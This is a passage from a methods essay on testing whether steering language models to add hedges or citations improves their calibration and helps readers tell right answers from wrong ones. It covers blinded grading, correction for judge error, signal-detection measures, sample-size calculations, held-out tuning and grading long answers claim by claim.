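To avoid these problems, the grader should see only the model's final answer and the reference answer, and should not know which arm the final answer came from. A program first extracts that answer, such as the title of a dissertation, from each response. If the model gives two titles without choosing one, the response counts as an abstention.

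Language models can find hedges reliably. In a check on 300 samples, Liu and Cohan's automatic method found every hedge people had marked, and 97% of the phrases it flagged were hedges. A person should still check a sample of the answers with hedges removed, because a word like "possibly" can be part of the answer, as in "possibly carcinogenic". Citations need a separate grade for whether the source exists and supports the claim.

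Even a judge that sees only bare answers makes mistakes. Researchers can correct for them if people also mark a sample of the answers:

share right = (share the judge accepts − b) ÷ (a − b)

Here, a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in a fuller statistical method.

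The sample must include answers from every arm. For the hedged answers that GPT-4o marked, the formula gives (0.640 − 0.114) ÷ (0.737 − 0.114) = 0.84, the correct value. Using the rates from the unhedged answers instead gives (0.640 − 0.179) ÷ (0.927 − 0.179) = 0.62, which is further from the correct value than the uncorrected 0.64.

### Testing the readers

Readers should see the full answers, with their markers. Each reader sees answers from one randomly chosen arm, without knowing that other arms exist. Some of the answers are right and some are wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects each one.

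A test needs to control for length, because a longer answer may look more thorough. Poelitz and colleagues kept average message lengths within about two words of each other across the three groups that saw descriptions. In a test of hedges, the unsteered answers could include a neutral phrase about as long as the hedge.

The table shows an invented example with three groups of readers. The last two rows apply if the model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right.

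| | Unsteered | A hedge on every answer | Hedges mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 62% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.90 | −0.41 | −0.29 |
| Answers accepted | 822 | 668 | 640 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 62% | 63% | 75% |

When every answer was hedged, readers accepted 154 fewer answers, but those they accepted were hardly more likely to be right. Targeted hedges helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, so they accepted 152 fewer wrong answers and only 30 fewer right ones. A survey about trust might not detect this difference, because the two groups that saw hedges accepted almost the same number of answers.

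### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ECE and the Brier score improve, but no more than with shifted confidence, and AUROC does not change | Average confidence is closer to accuracy, but the model is no better at identifying its errors |
| Accuracy on answered questions rises, right answers over all questions fall, and AUROC does not change | The model has become more cautious |
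| Random directions have the same effect | The disturbance caused the change, not the chosen direction |
| AUROC rises, shuffling removes the gain, and readers' d′ rises | The markers carry new information, and readers use it |
| AUROC rises and shuffling removes the gain, but readers' d′ does not change | The gain is real, but readers fail to notice it |
| AUROC does not change, and readers accept more, or fewer, of both right and wrong answers | Only the appearance of the answers has changed |
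| AUROC does not change, but readers' d′ rises | The content of the markers has probably given readers something to check |
| Right answers over all questions rise | The answers themselves have improved, whatever happened to confidence |

More than one row can apply. For example, a vector could make a model more cautious and slightly better at identifying its errors.

Readers could easily miss a real gain. If a model states 93% confidence in every right answer and 91% in every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but few readers would treat the two figures differently. The same could happen if it wrote "I believe" before right answers and "I think" before wrong ones. Making the wording differ more, then testing it on new readers, would be a better remedy than stronger steering, which might not help.

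### How many questions and readers?

If AUROC is about 0.70 and the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.016. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two arms at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its own standard error. If the arms were independent, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.065. Because both arms answer the same questions, their results should be correlated, which makes the comparison more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, a test with 1,000 distinct questions could detect a difference of about 0.046, and detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 2,300 distinct questions.

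For readers, a simple measure is the gap between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that each person accepts. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference in the average gap worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the gap between people. Suppose each person judges ten right and ten wrong answers, and accepts them at the rates in the unsteered example. Chance alone would then give the gap a standard deviation of about 17 points. If people's true gaps also have a standard deviation of 10 points, σ is about 20 points. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes 63 people in each arm, or 315 across all five arms. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 250 people in each arm.

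Poelitz and colleagues had about 42 people in each group, enough on these assumptions to detect a difference of about 12 points. The gap was 11.5 points smaller with model-driven hedges than with descriptions alone, so a larger study might have shown whether those hedges did harm.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are typical. If everyone judges the same 20 answers, the result may depend on which 20 were chosen, so each person should get a different selection from a pool of several hundred.

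To claim that steering did not change discrimination, researchers need to show that any change was too small to matter, and a statistically non-significant result does not show this. Dong and colleagues did show it for AUROC in the models trained to copy their own steered versions. The same kind of test on their physical questions was conclusive for only two of the four models.

### Choosing the steering strength on separate data

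Researchers usually try many settings and keep the best, and the best of many useless settings can look good by luck. Farina and colleagues tried five layers and nine strengths for each vector, or 45 combinations, on 100 X-rays. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points. If all 45 settings did nothing and their errors were independent, the best one would appear to raise accuracy by about 10 points on average. Real settings give similar results, so this apparent gain would be smaller, but not zero.

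Farina and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the final results on separate X-rays. When Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength on one half of their requests and measured the effect on the other, Phi-4's small shift towards calling tools did not hold up.

A steering test therefore needs separate sets of questions for building the vector, choosing its strength and measuring the result. The random vectors should go through the same search for the best setting. Otherwise, the test compares the real vector's best result from 45 settings with each random vector's result from only one.

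### New subjects

The final questions should include whole subjects that were not used to build or tune the vector. If a vector comes from trivia, researchers could test it on medicine, law and computer science dissertations. Liu and Cohan found that hedges can change meaning between subjects. In Khurana and colleagues' tests, citations affected the models' responses much less for legal claims than for general knowledge.

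The test should report results for each subject separately. If a vector lowers AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 in medicine and raises it from 0.60 to 0.70 in history, the average stays at 0.65 and hides a change that could matter to a doctor.

### Long answers with many claims

A test should grade each claim in a long answer separately. A program can split the answer into claims and record which ones have a hedge, a citation or a counterargument. An opening line such as "I may be wrong about some of this" applies to every claim, so it cannot help a reader decide which ones to trust.

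Researchers can then shuffle the markers in two ways. Moving them between claims in the same answer tests whether the model hedges the right claims. Swapping full sets of markers between answers tests whether the model hedges more in its less reliable answers. A model might hedge more in those answers but hedge the wrong claims within them, so readers would know which answers to doubt but not which claims.

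The results should include both the number and the share of claims that are right, because steering can raise the share by making answers shorter. An answer with two claims, both right, has a perfect score but may give the reader less information than one with nine right claims and one wrong.

Claims in the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 claims provide less evidence than 1,000 separate questions. With m claims in each answer and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number is:

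effective number = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the model gets the author of a dissertation wrong, its claims about the title, the year and the university may all be wrong for the same reason. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, the 1,000 claims provide about as much information as 357 independent ones. Adding more answers would help more than adding more claims to each answer.
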